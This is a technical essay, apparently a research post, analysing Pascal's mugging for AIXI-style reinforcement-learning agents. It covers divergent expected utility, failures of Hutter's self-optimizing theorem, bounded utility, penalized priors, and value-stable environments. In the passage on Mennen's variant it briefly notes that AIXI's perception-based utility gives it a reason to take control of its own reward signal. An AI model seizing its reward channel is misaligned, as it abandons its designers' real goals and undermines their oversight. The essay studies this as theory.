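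Looking only at the difference between two actions doesn't avoid the infinities. The environments in de Blanc's 2009 proof ignore what the agent does, so they cancel out. But a few extra bits can turn each one into an environment that delivers its enormous payoff only if the agent pays the mugger, or only if it refuses. The difference between paying and refusing therefore includes infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it doesn't converge either.

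Choosing an order in which to add the terms is no solution. The LessWrong post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives an example in which outcome $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $(-2)^n/n$. Adding the terms in their usual order gives

$$-1+\tfrac12-\tfrac13+\tfrac14-\cdots = -\ln 2 \approx -0.69.$$

Taking four positive terms after each negative one gives exactly 0. The same gamble is therefore slightly bad or neutral depending on the order of the terms, and nothing about the gamble favours one order. The terms in de Blanc's sums don't even shrink to zero, so no order gives a finite total.

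More recent work on AIXI's utility function keeps the bound in a less obvious form. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a more general utility function on histories. They require this function to be continuous to ensure that a best policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of any infinite history nearly determines that history's utility. Without this condition, an agent may have no best policy even in a world it knows perfectly. In their example, an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action in cycle $t$. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more cycle always earns more.

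Continuity also forces utility to be bounded, because each cycle has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions. If utility were unbounded, it would remain unbounded after at least one possible first cycle, then after at least one possible second cycle following that one, and so on. These cycles would form an infinite history. However much of that history had passed, the utility could still end up above any given number, which continuity rules out. The bell example violates continuity in this way, because a long silence may end in an enormous utility or continue forever and be worth 0.

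### Why more evidence doesn't help

De Blanc's theorems already take the agent's experience into account, so the agent can't count on learning that none of these fantastic worlds is real. In the 2007 paper, the sum includes only functions that match all the known results. In the 2009 paper, de Blanc updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule on everything the agent has done and seen.

Updating can't remove the troublesome environments or even lower their weights, because each of them predicted the agent's past observations perfectly. If the agent had given those observations a probability of one in a thousand, the weights would rise a thousandfold.

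A program that has to reproduce a longer past is usually longer. A million bits of irregular observations add about a million bits to $C$ in the family of happy lives. This divides every prior weight in the family by the same enormous factor, but an infinite sum divided by a fixed number is still infinite. If rewards were bounded, the same reduction could easily make the family's expected payoff smaller than the stake.

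*Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* proves a converse. Suppose the sum of probabilities times the absolute values of utilities is finite before the agent sees any evidence. After it observes any evidence $Y$ with positive probability,

$$\sum_n P(X_n \mid Y)\,|U(X_n)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(Y)}\sum_n P(X_n)\,|U(X_n)|,$$

so the new sum is finite too. Finite evidence therefore can't spoil a convergent expectation, and under the universal prior it can't repair one that diverges for the reasons de Blanc gives. A remedy has to change the utility function, the hypotheses or the way the agent chooses.

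### Where Hutter's proof fails

The self-optimizing theorem has a separate problem with unbounded rewards. Hutter's proof uses Lemma 2 to show that the rival policy's weighted average loss tends to zero, and this lemma needs a maximum reward that all the environments share.

Without a common maximum, the lemma is false. Give environment $n$ the weight $2^{-n}$, and let the rival's loss there be $2^n$ at time $n$ and zero at all other times. The loss in environment $n$ is then zero after time $n$. But the weighted average is 1 at every time $t$, because environment $t$ contributes $2^{-t}\cdot 2^t = 1$ and the others contribute nothing.

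After time 7, for example, the rival loses nothing in the first seven environments, which hold more than 99 percent of the weight, but the remaining environments still contribute the full 1. Lemma 1 still holds, but its bound on the Bayes agent's loss stays at $1/w_\mu$ forever.

The proof therefore fails when rewards are unbounded, and a mugger who keeps doubling his promise shows that the theorem fails too. As in the previous section, refusing him earns 0.5 and paying him earns 0.4. The agent gives a weight of one half to the world in which he never delivers. In world $n$, which has weight $2^{-(n+1)}$, paying in cycle $n$ brings a single reward of $2^{n+1}$, and paying in any other cycle brings nothing extra.

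A policy of never paying is self-optimizing for this whole class. It loses nothing if the mugger is a fraud. In world $n$ it misses one reward of a fixed size, so its average loss per cycle goes to zero as the lifetime grows. If Hutter's theorem applied, the Bayes agent would also be self-optimizing.

Instead, it pays a fraud in every cycle of its life. By cycle 21, after 20 broken promises, it is more than 99.9999 percent sure that the man is a fraud and gives the next payment about a 1 in 2.1 million chance of working. But the promised reward is now 4,194,304, so the expected gain is about 2, for a stake of 0.1. The expected gain exceeds the stake in every later cycle too, so the agent keeps paying and loses 0.1 each time. Over a million cycles it makes a million payments, whereas the agent with bounded rewards in the previous section's main example made only 1,741.

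The expected utilities in this example are all finite, because an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles can collect rewards only in the first $m$ worlds. Each world also has its own maximum reward. The theorem fails only because no single maximum applies to all the worlds.

### Can AIXI reason its way out of any finite mugging?

A LessWrong commenter discussing Hutter's paper concluded that AIXI would eventually reason its way out of any finite mugging. This is right for a single promise of fixed size, if the agent can see the promise fail and has no other enormous rewards to consider.

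Suppose the mugger repeatedly asks for a stake $c$ and promises a reward of $X$ in the very next cycle. Treating each offer as a separate bet, the agent pays only while it thinks the probability of success is above $c/X$. If $w$ is its prior weight on the world in which he is a fraud, the previous section's limit of $\ln(1/w)$ means that a fraud can collect at most

$$\frac{X}{c}\,\ln\frac1w$$

payments. With a stake of 0.1, a promise of 1,000 and a prior weight of one half on fraud, that is about 6,900. For a promise of 3^^^^3, the limit is still finite, but no agent in our universe could live long enough to reach it.

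The conclusion doesn't carry over to a mugger whose promises are all finite but can be arbitrarily large. The agent facing the doubling mugger stops believing each promise as soon as it fails. But it never stops paying, because the next promise is twice as large and the agent has no evidence yet that this one will fail.

An AIXI with unbounded rewards would be even worse off, since it has to consider all possible promises at once, including those nobody has made. The other commenter in that discussion suspected this, writing that anyone who tried to formalize Yudkowsky's argument would end up trying to compare infinities.

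## Can expected utility be made finite, and at what price?

A designer can help an agent with unbounded rewards compare its options by limiting utility, giving less prior weight to worlds with enormous stakes, or replacing the rule of maximizing expected utility. Several of these changes make expected utility finite. But Hutter's theorem requires more than that, and an agent with finite expected utilities may still pay the mugger.

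### Bounded utility

If every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, every expected utility also lies between 0 and 1, whatever the prior. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility like this may be the simplest solution. The bound also restores one condition of Hutter's theorem, provided it applies to the reward in each cycle. Bounding the utility of a whole life also makes expectations finite, but the theorem is about rewards added up across cycles, and the utility of a whole life generally isn't such a sum.

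The drawback appears when the agent gets close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate it with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1 percent less likely to work. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 that it works.

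In a series of swaps that each accept a slightly lower probability for a much larger payoff, every swap can look good while the series as a whole looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. Under a reckless theory, an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure good. Under a timid theory, a slight drop in probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however large the payoff becomes. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

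Suppose that $n$ years of happy life are worth $n/(n+100)$. The agent accepts the first five swaps, which leave it with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth, which offers a million years at 99.4 percent. It would also refuse 3^^^^3 years at 99.4 percent, because 100,000 years are already worth slightly more than 0.999 and no number of years is worth as much as 1. Similarly, if AIXI is certain to earn 0.999 in every future cycle, it will turn down any improvement that carries a 0.2 percent risk of losing all future reward.

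Beckstead and Thomas give a case in which the possible loss is small, to answer the reply that even a small risk to something enormous is a serious matter. A mechanism has a 10 percent chance of being activated, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers to redesign it so that it usually saves 10,000 lives when activated, but saves only 999 in one activation out of a hundred. This looks like an excellent change. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives or, in the same rare failure, 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with a probability of 9.9 percent and otherwise none. A timid theory can rank this below the original. If it does, it must reject at least one of the steps, even though each step multiplies the lives saved in a success by ten and saves only one fewer life in a failure, which is 99 times less likely.

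Bounded value can also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. If remote galaxies once contained enough happy lives to bring the total value of the world close to its limit, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth would add almost no value. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt, and his later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of it against criticism by Russell and Goodsell. AIXI avoids this problem because it ignores past rewards and any lives that don't affect its own rewards.

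Wilkinson concludes that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. One of his arguments uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number. The utility function $n/(n+100)$ violates this if we measure value in years. Under this function, a 90 percent chance of two years is better than one year for certain, but a 90 percent chance of 2,000 years is worse than 1,000 years for certain.

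How much this matters depends on whether each extra unit of a good should count for less as the total grows. Many people would accept the reversal for years of one person's life. It is harder to accept for lives saved, since the thousandth person has as much to lose as the first. Beckstead and Thomas similarly think a limit is more plausible for years of happy life than for other goods, and they are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get.

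The usual objection to recklessness is that giving up a certain good for a one-in-10^100 chance seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1 million. His warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the devil's swaps, which seem attractive partly because a 0.1 percent drop in probability feels negligible.

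A better argument for bounded utility is that unbounded utility conflicts with principles that seem even harder to give up. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published impossibility results of this kind in 2022. One such argument uses a gamble that gives a utility of 3 with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each prize with a coin flip between the next prize and nothing improves every prize, since an even chance of 9 is worth 4.5, which is more than 3, and the same holds for every later prize. So the new gamble should be better. But it gives nothing with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the old gamble with the prize of 3 removed, so it should be worse.

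If utility is bounded, prizes can't keep tripling in value, so the contradiction can't arise. An agent with unbounded utility has to drop a principle or refuse to consider such gambles. It can refuse if its prior makes every expectation finite. As the previous section noted, no evidence can then make an expectation infinite, so the agent can never come to believe it faces this gamble.

### A prior that penalizes large stakes

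The economist Robin Hanson suggested a prior of this kind in the original discussion of Yudkowsky's mugger. The number of people hurt, he argued, should have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, developed this into a "leverage penalty". In a world of $X$ people, very few can determine the fate of all $X$, so a randomly chosen person has at most about a $100/X$ chance of being one of them. If the mugger claims that five dollars will save 3^^^3 lives, that number appears in both the payoff and the penalty, so it cancels out.

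The penalty creates a problem that gives Yudkowsky's post its title. The mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky, and the victim still tells him that his claim is far too improbable to believe. No human could take in enough evidence to change this, because Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^(10^26), which is negligible compared with 3^^^3. The victim then goes to work, where a colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The victim has to reject these too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex (10^(10^100)) people, whose existence depends on what people on Earth do now.

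More modest stakes don't cause this trouble. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that its future depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The penalty gives this scenario a prior probability of about 10^−68. Overcoming it takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and by his estimate the eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. The writer Gwern Branwen objects in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that someone with this prior would start out thinking that humanity's chance of affecting global warming was one in hundreds of billions or less. They would, but ordinary evidence could quickly change their mind.

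Yudkowsky also found a partial reply for the extreme cases. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The victim's probability rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3, so the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, and the victim pays. The victim responds in proportion to the evidence, whether the mugger has promised 3^^^3 lives or 3^^^4. Yudkowsky was still uneasy about a victim who hands over the money while maintaining that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

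He himself would respond to the gap in the sky by questioning the prior. People can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs, so strong evidence for something they thought almost impossible suggests that they got the original probability wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and has already worked out exactly what its prior implies, so it can only update.

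The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 3^^^3 to saving 3^^^3 lives, the offer has an expected value of one life, which is still worth far more than five dollars. The agent can also imagine infinitely many offers with this expected value, and these values sum to infinity. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty and says the total "should converge".

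A simple calculation for an agent like AIXI supports him. Let $R_\nu$ be the largest reward that environment $\nu$ can give in a single cycle, and assume it is at least 1. Give the environment a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}/R_\nu$. Then

$$\sum_\nu \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}}{R_\nu}\,R_\nu = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)} \le 1,$$

so the expected reward in any cycle is finite. Environments with no maximum reward get no weight at all.

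Besides making the expectation finite, this prior restores Hutter's theorem for fixed lifetimes, as long as some sequence of policies is self-optimizing for the whole class. Hutter's Lemma 2 requires that environments far down the list contribute little to the rival policy's average loss. A shared maximum reward guarantees this, but so does a finite sum of weights times maximum rewards.

The mugger who doubles his promise every cycle shows the difference. In the previous section, world $n$ had weight $2^{-(n+1)}$ and a reward of $2^{n+1}$, and the agent paid a fraud forever. If we divide each weight by the reward and rescale so that the fraud keeps a weight of one half, world $n$ has weight $1.5/4^n$. The agent now pays a fraud only five times. By the sixth offer, the expected gain has fallen to about 0.094, less than the stake of 0.1, so the agent never pays again.

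Any prior that gives finite expectations for an unbounded, computable utility function of perceptions must violate de Blanc's condition that the weight of every computable environment stays above a computable positive limit. The prior above violates it by excluding environments without a maximum reward. In general, no program can compute the largest reward that another program will ever give, so a designer couldn't simply write down this prior and run it.

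The probability that the mugger will keep a promise must fall at least as fast as the promise grows, or the mugger can win by naming a larger number. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern prefers exactly the same rate, which he calls a linear relationship. He imagines a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of 20 dollars once, and promises correspondingly less each time. An agent whose probability falls faster than the promise grows might accept every small offer and reject the large one, although the totals are identical.

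This isn't a strong reason to avoid a faster decline, because the 2,000 offers come from the same man, and an agent that knows more are coming can judge them together. A strictly linear rule also can't work for every possible promise. If the probability that the mugger delivers exactly $N$ units is proportional to $1/N$ for every whole number $N$, the probabilities add up to infinity. The complexity penalty avoids this by making the probability fall faster than $1/N$ overall.

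Gwern also objects that in an infinite universe everyone could be in a position to affect $X$ people. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity may be at fault. That hardly solves the problem for an agent that may live in an infinite universe. Gwern's objection matters less for a version of AIXI that penalizes environments by the size of their rewards, because that penalty doesn't depend on the number of people affected.

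*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the general approach. It takes refusing the mugger to be obviously rational, and presents extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken as the most promising justification. The post concedes that an agent with such a prior may still take some long-shot gambles, and the agent that pays the doubling mugger five times is a mild example.

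### A prior that penalizes computing time

Simulating 3^^^3 people takes a short program but an enormous amount of computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes that computation. In a simplified form, a program of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps to produce a history gets a weight of about $2^{-\ell}/t$. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

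This suppresses payoffs that a program can produce only by doing a proportionate amount of work. If each simulated life takes at least one step, a program that simulates $N$ lives has a weight of at most $2^{-\ell}/N$. The mugger's number $N$ cancels out, as it does with the leverage penalty, so the program contributes at most $2^{-\ell}$ to the expected number of lives, and the sum over all programs converges.

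Even when expected utility is finite, it can favour paying the mugger. Suppose the best ordinary explanation of what the agent has seen takes as much computation as simulating 100 billion lives, and the mugger's story takes 50 more bits to state than that explanation. If he promises to save a far larger number of simulated people, the expected number of lives saved is about $10^{11}/2^{50}$, or roughly 0.0001. But if his story takes only 20 more bits, the expected number is about 95,000, and an agent that cares about simulated people should pay.

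The speed prior doesn't suppress payoffs that are quick to write down. A program can print a number with $t$ binary digits in about $t$ steps, so the prior divides its weight by only about $t$, while the reward can be about $2^t$. For each $t$, some such program has weight at least $1/(t^2(\log t)^2)$, up to a constant factor. The products of weight and reward grow without limit, so the expected reward is infinite. Convergence can therefore be proved only for utilities that grow slowly enough compared with computing time, not for an AIXI whose rewards are arbitrary numbers.

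A finite expectation is not enough for Hutter's theorem to follow. Its proof divides by a fixed prior weight for the true environment, but under the speed prior a program's weight keeps shrinking as it runs. Yudkowsky's objection that such a prior favours a painted backdrop of galaxies over real ones also applies.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another option is to change how the agent chooses, leaving the prior and the utilities alone. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. This rule would deal with the mugger, but what it ignores depends on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. That is far too probable to ignore as a single outcome, but if one divides it into a huge number of slightly different ways the ten years could go, each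 may fall below the threshold.

AIXI sums over complete histories, which divide the future very finely. If the environment flips a fair coin in each of the next 100 cycles and shows the agent the results, no complete history has a probability above $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. An agent that ignored every history less likely than one in a quadrillion would therefore ignore every possible future.

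Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible payoffs from worst to best and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below a threshold, except to break ties. The remaining payoffs lie within finite limits, so their expected value is finite. But breaking a tie means comparing the ignored payoffs, and their sums may still diverge if utility is unbounded.

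*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit an agent that ignores small probabilities. Suppose the agent treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero. Someone offers to roll a 20-sided die and pay it a penny on any number from 1 to 19, if it agrees to hand over everything it owns on a 20. The agent treats losing as impossible, so it accepts every roll until the 20 comes up. If the threshold is lower, the same bet works with a die that has more sides. Tail discounting has the same weakness if the chance of losing is below its threshold.

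Hutter's proof fails for an agent that ignores small probabilities. Lemma 1 requires the agent to have the highest expected value under the mixture, but this agent maximizes something else, so another policy may have a lower average loss. In the earlier case of the man who asks for money in every cycle, the agent might never test an honest man whose prior weight was below the threshold, however long the agent's lifetime.

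### Other utility functions

An unbounded utility function can have a finite expectation under the universal prior if it grows slowly enough, but de Blanc's theorem implies that no such function of perceptions is computable. De Blanc gives the example of a utility function equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence of perceptions, and says that every policy then has finite expected utility. This is true under the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives the $i$-th program in a list a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. The number of programs up to a given length roughly doubles with each extra bit, so this prior penalizes long programs far more heavily than AIXI's prior does.

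Under AIXI's prior, the example fails. For each number $n$, consider an environment that outputs $n$ and then nothing but blanks. By Hutter's upper limit on $K(n)$, its weight is at least about $1/(n(\log n)^2)$. For a typical $n$, the complexity of what the agent sees is about $\log n$. The contribution to expected utility is therefore at least about

$$\frac{1}{n(\log n)^2}\cdot \log n = \frac{1}{n\log n},$$

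up to a constant factor, and the sum of $1/(n \log n)$ over all $n$ is infinite. It grows extremely slowly, but it never settles.

A utility function that grows even more slowly would work, since one can always multiply the terms of a convergent series by factors that grow without limit but slowly enough to keep the sum finite. However, no computer could calculate such a utility, and it is hard to see why anyone would want an agent to maximize it. This function also would not restore the shared maximum reward in Hutter's theorem.

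De Blanc also suggests considering fewer environments. If the agent considers only finitely many, and each has a maximum reward, the largest of these maxima bounds the reward in all of them. Hutter's theorem then applies again if self-optimizing policies exist for the class. But a class that small may leave out the true environment.

His remaining suggestion is a utility function that doesn't depend on perceptions alone. Alex Mennen designed such a variant of AIXI in 2012, one of several alternatives that Wyeth and Hutter cite. AIXI's utility depends only on what it perceives, which gives it a reason to take control of its own reward signal. In Mennen's variant, utility depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so the agent's goals can concern what really happens. This doesn't remove the infinities, so Mennen assumes that utility is bounded.

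He adds another condition for agents that live forever. If successive action sequences match a limit sequence for more and more steps, their utilities in any given world must approach the utility of the limit sequence. This ensures that a best policy exists. But the condition applies to each world separately, so each world has its own maximum utility, and these maxima can grow without limit from one world to the next, as they do in the doubling mugger's worlds. The assumption of bounded utility is therefore still necessary.

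Wyeth and Hutter define utility on the agent's history instead, and their continuity condition covers all histories at once, so it forces utility to be bounded. They also require utility to be zero or more, and they assign a utility to histories that stop. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing perceptions, so the probabilities of the possible next perceptions add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and give each life that ends its own utility, or as ignorance about what comes next.

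For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst about whatever the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to futures worth 1, the remaining 0.3 is missing, and the worst possible future is worth 0. The Choquet value is then 0.7. If the missing probability instead means death, and a life that ends now is worth 0.5, the value is 0.85.

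This pessimism does not generally protect the agent against the mugger. It affects only the missing probability, and the program in which he keeps his promise still counts in full because it continues to produce perceptions. If utility were unbounded, the Choquet integral could be infinite. The mugger's offer has limited value to this agent only because continuity already bounds utility.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that their agent has a best policy, but not that it is self-optimizing. They note that such guarantees are hard to prove for agents that face such a wide range of environments. Hutter's Lemma 1 still holds if missing probability is interpreted as death, because a policy's expected utility under the mixture is still the weighted average of its expected utilities in the individual environments. The difficulty is that, with a continuous utility function, a long enough history nearly fixes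 the final utility, so every policy is almost optimal from then on, including one that pays every mugger. Hutter avoids this by dividing future reward by $\Gamma_k$, the remaining discount weight, but a general utility function has no obvious equivalent of $\Gamma_k$.

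## In which environments does the theorem hold?

Bounded rewards keep AIXI's expected utilities finite, but Hutter's theorem also requires that some policy be self-optimizing for the class of environments. This requirement makes precise what the LessWrong commenter called "reasonable environments." Many classes that include muggers meet it, but the class AIXI uses, which contains all computable environments, does not.

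### An offer the agent can't take back

Suppose the mugger appears once, in the first cycle, and asks for everything the agent needs to earn reward. If the agent refuses, it earns 0.5 per cycle. If it hands everything over, it earns 1 per cycle if the mugger is honest and 0 if he is lying.

An agent that knew he was honest would pay, and would earn $m$ over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. An agent that knew he was lying would refuse and earn $0.5m$. An agent that doesn't know has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it must pay with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected losses are

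$$0.5\,m\,(1-q)\ \text{ if he is honest,} \qquad 0.5\,m\,q\ \text{ if he is lying.}$$

The two losses always add up to $0.5m$, so the losses per cycle add up to 0.5 however long the agent lives. They therefore can't both go to zero, and no sequence of policies is self-optimizing for a class that contains both worlds.

Waiting doesn't help the agent, because refusing teaches it nothing about the mugger. Suppose he repeats his offer in every cycle and the agent first accepts in cycle $t$. It then loses $0.5(t-1)$ if he is honest, because it could have paid earlier, and $0.5(m-t+1)$ if he is lying. These two losses again add up to $0.5m$.

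Hutter's HeavenHell example is a starker version of this proof. It uses the pair of environments mentioned earlier, in which the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent ruin. He concluded that no universal model, including AIXI, can in general be self-optimizing. Hutter also noted in the 2002 paper containing the theorem that not all classes of environments admit self-optimizing policies.

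A short program can generate each of the mugger's two worlds, so AIXI's class of environments contains both. No policy can be self-optimizing for both worlds, so none can be self-optimizing for all computable environments. The theorem's premise therefore fails for AIXI.

AIXI may well refuse to pay, and be right to. As the section on bounded rewards showed, an agent that earns 0.5 risks all its future reward only if it thinks the mugger is more likely than not to be honest. But if AIXI refuses and he is honest, it gets only half the reward it could have had, however long it lives.

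The theorem can still hold for a one-time offer if the stake is small. Suppose the mugger asks once for 0.1 and promises a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the class contains two worlds, one where he is honest and one where he is lying. Paying is self-optimizing for this class, because it loses nothing if he is honest and only 0.1 in total if he is lying. The Bayes agent for this class therefore pays a stranger, if it lives long enough. But if we add a third world, in which paying him brings a reward of 0 forever, no policy is self-optimizing for all three. AIXI has to consider this third world too.

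### Ruin that counts as success

The discounted version of Hutter's theorem ignores past losses, so after the first cycle every policy counts as optimal in both worlds. An agent that has given everything to a liar counts as optimal because it has nothing left to gain. So does an agent that refused an honest man who never comes back, because it earns 0.5 and can no longer do better.

When the mugger returns in every cycle, an agent is asymptotically optimal in both worlds only if it eventually gives him everything. An agent that always refuses is not asymptotically optimal if the mugger is honest, because it could still raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 by giving in. An agent that hands everything over in the first cycle is asymptotically optimal in both worlds. It earns 1 if the mugger is honest, and if he is lying it earns 0, which is the best reward still available once it has given everything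 away.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* draws the same conclusion about traps in general. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. The thesis sums this up in a sentence credited to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

However, the discounted theorem doesn't imply that the Bayes agent will pay the returning mugger. If the agent has refused so far, no other policy can take over and do well in both worlds, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that gives a weight of 0.0001 to the mugger being honest refuses him forever. This makes the agent permanently suboptimal if he is telling the truth, though most people would call the refusal sensible.

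Hutter also proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. By this measure, a ruinous first choice is a single mistake, which he thought fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would go to zero in every relevant environment, though strange ones might be exceptions. Like the discounted theorem, this measure does not capture the lasting loss from a ruinous choice. An agent that gives everything to a liar makes only one wrong decision, because no later action makes any difference, while an agent that refuses an honest man who keeps asking makes one in every cycle.

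### Worlds that forgive mistakes

The agent must be able to make mistakes while it learns, so a suitable class must contain only environments where it can recover from them. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) examines how recoverable those mistakes have to be.

Hutter's main example, the ergodic Markov decision processes, can include a mugger who keeps asking for a small stake, but not one who ends the agent's existence, because it excludes states that the agent can't leave. A permanent reward also makes a process non-ergodic. In the earlier example where the $k$-th payment brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle, the agent can't return to the time before that payment. The class of environments in that example still has a self-optimizing policy.

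Hutter also lists classes that qualify without being ordinary Markov processes, including repeated games, prediction problems and ergodic processes that depend on the last $k$ observations instead of only the last one. This third class can include a mugger with a limited memory.

An environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes can still take extremely long to learn. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of $N$ always earns a reward of 1 and the others always earn 0. For instance, a mugger might promise to pay for the right 100-bit password. Each wrong guess wastes only one cycle, so this is a bandit problem and the theorem applies. But there are about $10^{30}$ possible passwords, and whatever order the agent tries them in, it could need about that many guesses to find the right one.

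Ryabko and Hutter note that the agent only needs to be able to get back to high rewards, not to its earlier state. They define an environment as *recoverable* if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best possible long-run average. (They use the upper limit of the average, since an average may keep fluctuating.) The case where a liar takes everything isn't recoverable, because the best average falls from 0.5 to 0.

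Their main condition is stricter because it also requires the agent to recover quickly. They explain it with two people. A takes $k$ actions, possibly all bad, and then learns what the environment is really like. B has acted optimally from the beginning. An environment is *value-stable* if A can earn as much reward as B from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. If that loss is $\sqrt{k}$, for example, A's later reward falls short of B's by at most about 100 units after 10,000 bad actions, and by at most about 1,000 after a million.

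In the formal definition, $r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}$ is roughly the reward that B expects from cycle $k$ to cycle $k+n$, and $r^{p}_{k..k+n}$ is the reward that A gets over the same period by following a recovery policy $p$. For every history, there must be such a policy with

$$\mathbf{P}\bigl(r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}-r^{p}_{k..k+n} > d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{history}\bigr)\;\le\;\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

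Here $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is the allowance for past mistakes and must grow more slowly than $k$. The term $n\varepsilon$ allows for an arbitrarily small loss per cycle. The bound $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ on the probability of a larger loss must have a finite sum over all $n$ and be the same for every history.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, measured by the average of its actual rewards over an endless life. The policy they construct acts on a working hypothesis about its environment, but from time to time it acts as if it were in another environment from the class, one that would allow a higher average reward. If the higher reward doesn't appear, the policy eventually drops that environment and tries the next. A mugger's promise describes such an environment, so this policy pays him for long enough to find out that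 the promise is false. This doesn't lower its long-run average reward, because in a value-stable environment the policy can recover from its mistakes.

All finite ergodic Markov decision processes are value-stable, and so are the worlds in the example where the $k$-th payment works. If the mugger is a fraud, the agent can stop paying at any time and earn 0.5 again. If the tenth payment is the one that works, an agent that has always refused needs ten payments to catch up. With each payment it earns 0.6 less than an agent that already earns 1, so it loses 6 in total, however late it starts.

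### A mugger who demands patience

An environment can let the agent recover from every mistake and still not be value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter describe a ladder of levers on which only the lowest lever gives reward. The agent can move only one step at a time, so after $k$ steps up it needs $k$ steps down before it can get reward again.

A mugger could set up the same situation with debt. Suppose that each payment to him leaves the agent with one cycle of unpaid work, and that the agent earns nothing while it is in debt and 1 per cycle otherwise. The agent can always work off the debt, so the environment is recoverable. But this takes as many cycles as the agent spent paying him, so the environment isn't value-stable. It would be value-stable if a single action cleared the whole debt.

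This difference matters because slow recovery alone can make it impossible to be self-optimizing. Ryabko and Hutter prove this with a class of environments that, with the rewards halved, works well as a mugging. Refusing earns 0.5 and paying earns 0. In the world where the mugger is a fraud, this never changes. In world $s$, each payment earns 1 once the agent has refused at least $s$ times and has at some point paid more times in a row than it has refused in total.

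No choice here is irreversible. After 1,000 refusals, an agent can still meet the second condition by paying 1,001 times in a row. But it doesn't know $s$, so if these payments bring nothing, it may not have refused often enough yet. To do well in every honest world, it has to try again after 10,000 refusals, after a million, and so on forever. At the end of each attempt, it has paid more often than it has refused. If the man is a fraud, its average reward is then below 0.25, when it could have been 0.5. This happens infinitely often, so the average doesn't converge to 0.5, and no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

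Ryabko and Hutter point out that without the fraud, the class does have a self-optimizing policy, even though the remaining worlds aren't value-stable. Value-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for such a policy to exist.

Knowing its lifetime also helps the agent. With a lifetime of a million cycles, it can refuse 1,000 times, pay 1,001 times and then go back to refusing if nothing has happened. If the mugger is a fraud, it loses about 500 units of reward, or 0.0005 per cycle. With a lifetime of $m$ cycles, it can refuse about $\sqrt{m}$ times and then pay about $\sqrt{m}$ times. The loss per cycle goes to zero as $m$ grows, and for any $s$, a long enough lifetime includes enough refusals. Hutter's theorem for fixed lifetimes therefore covers this mugger, although no single policy for an endless life can cope with him.

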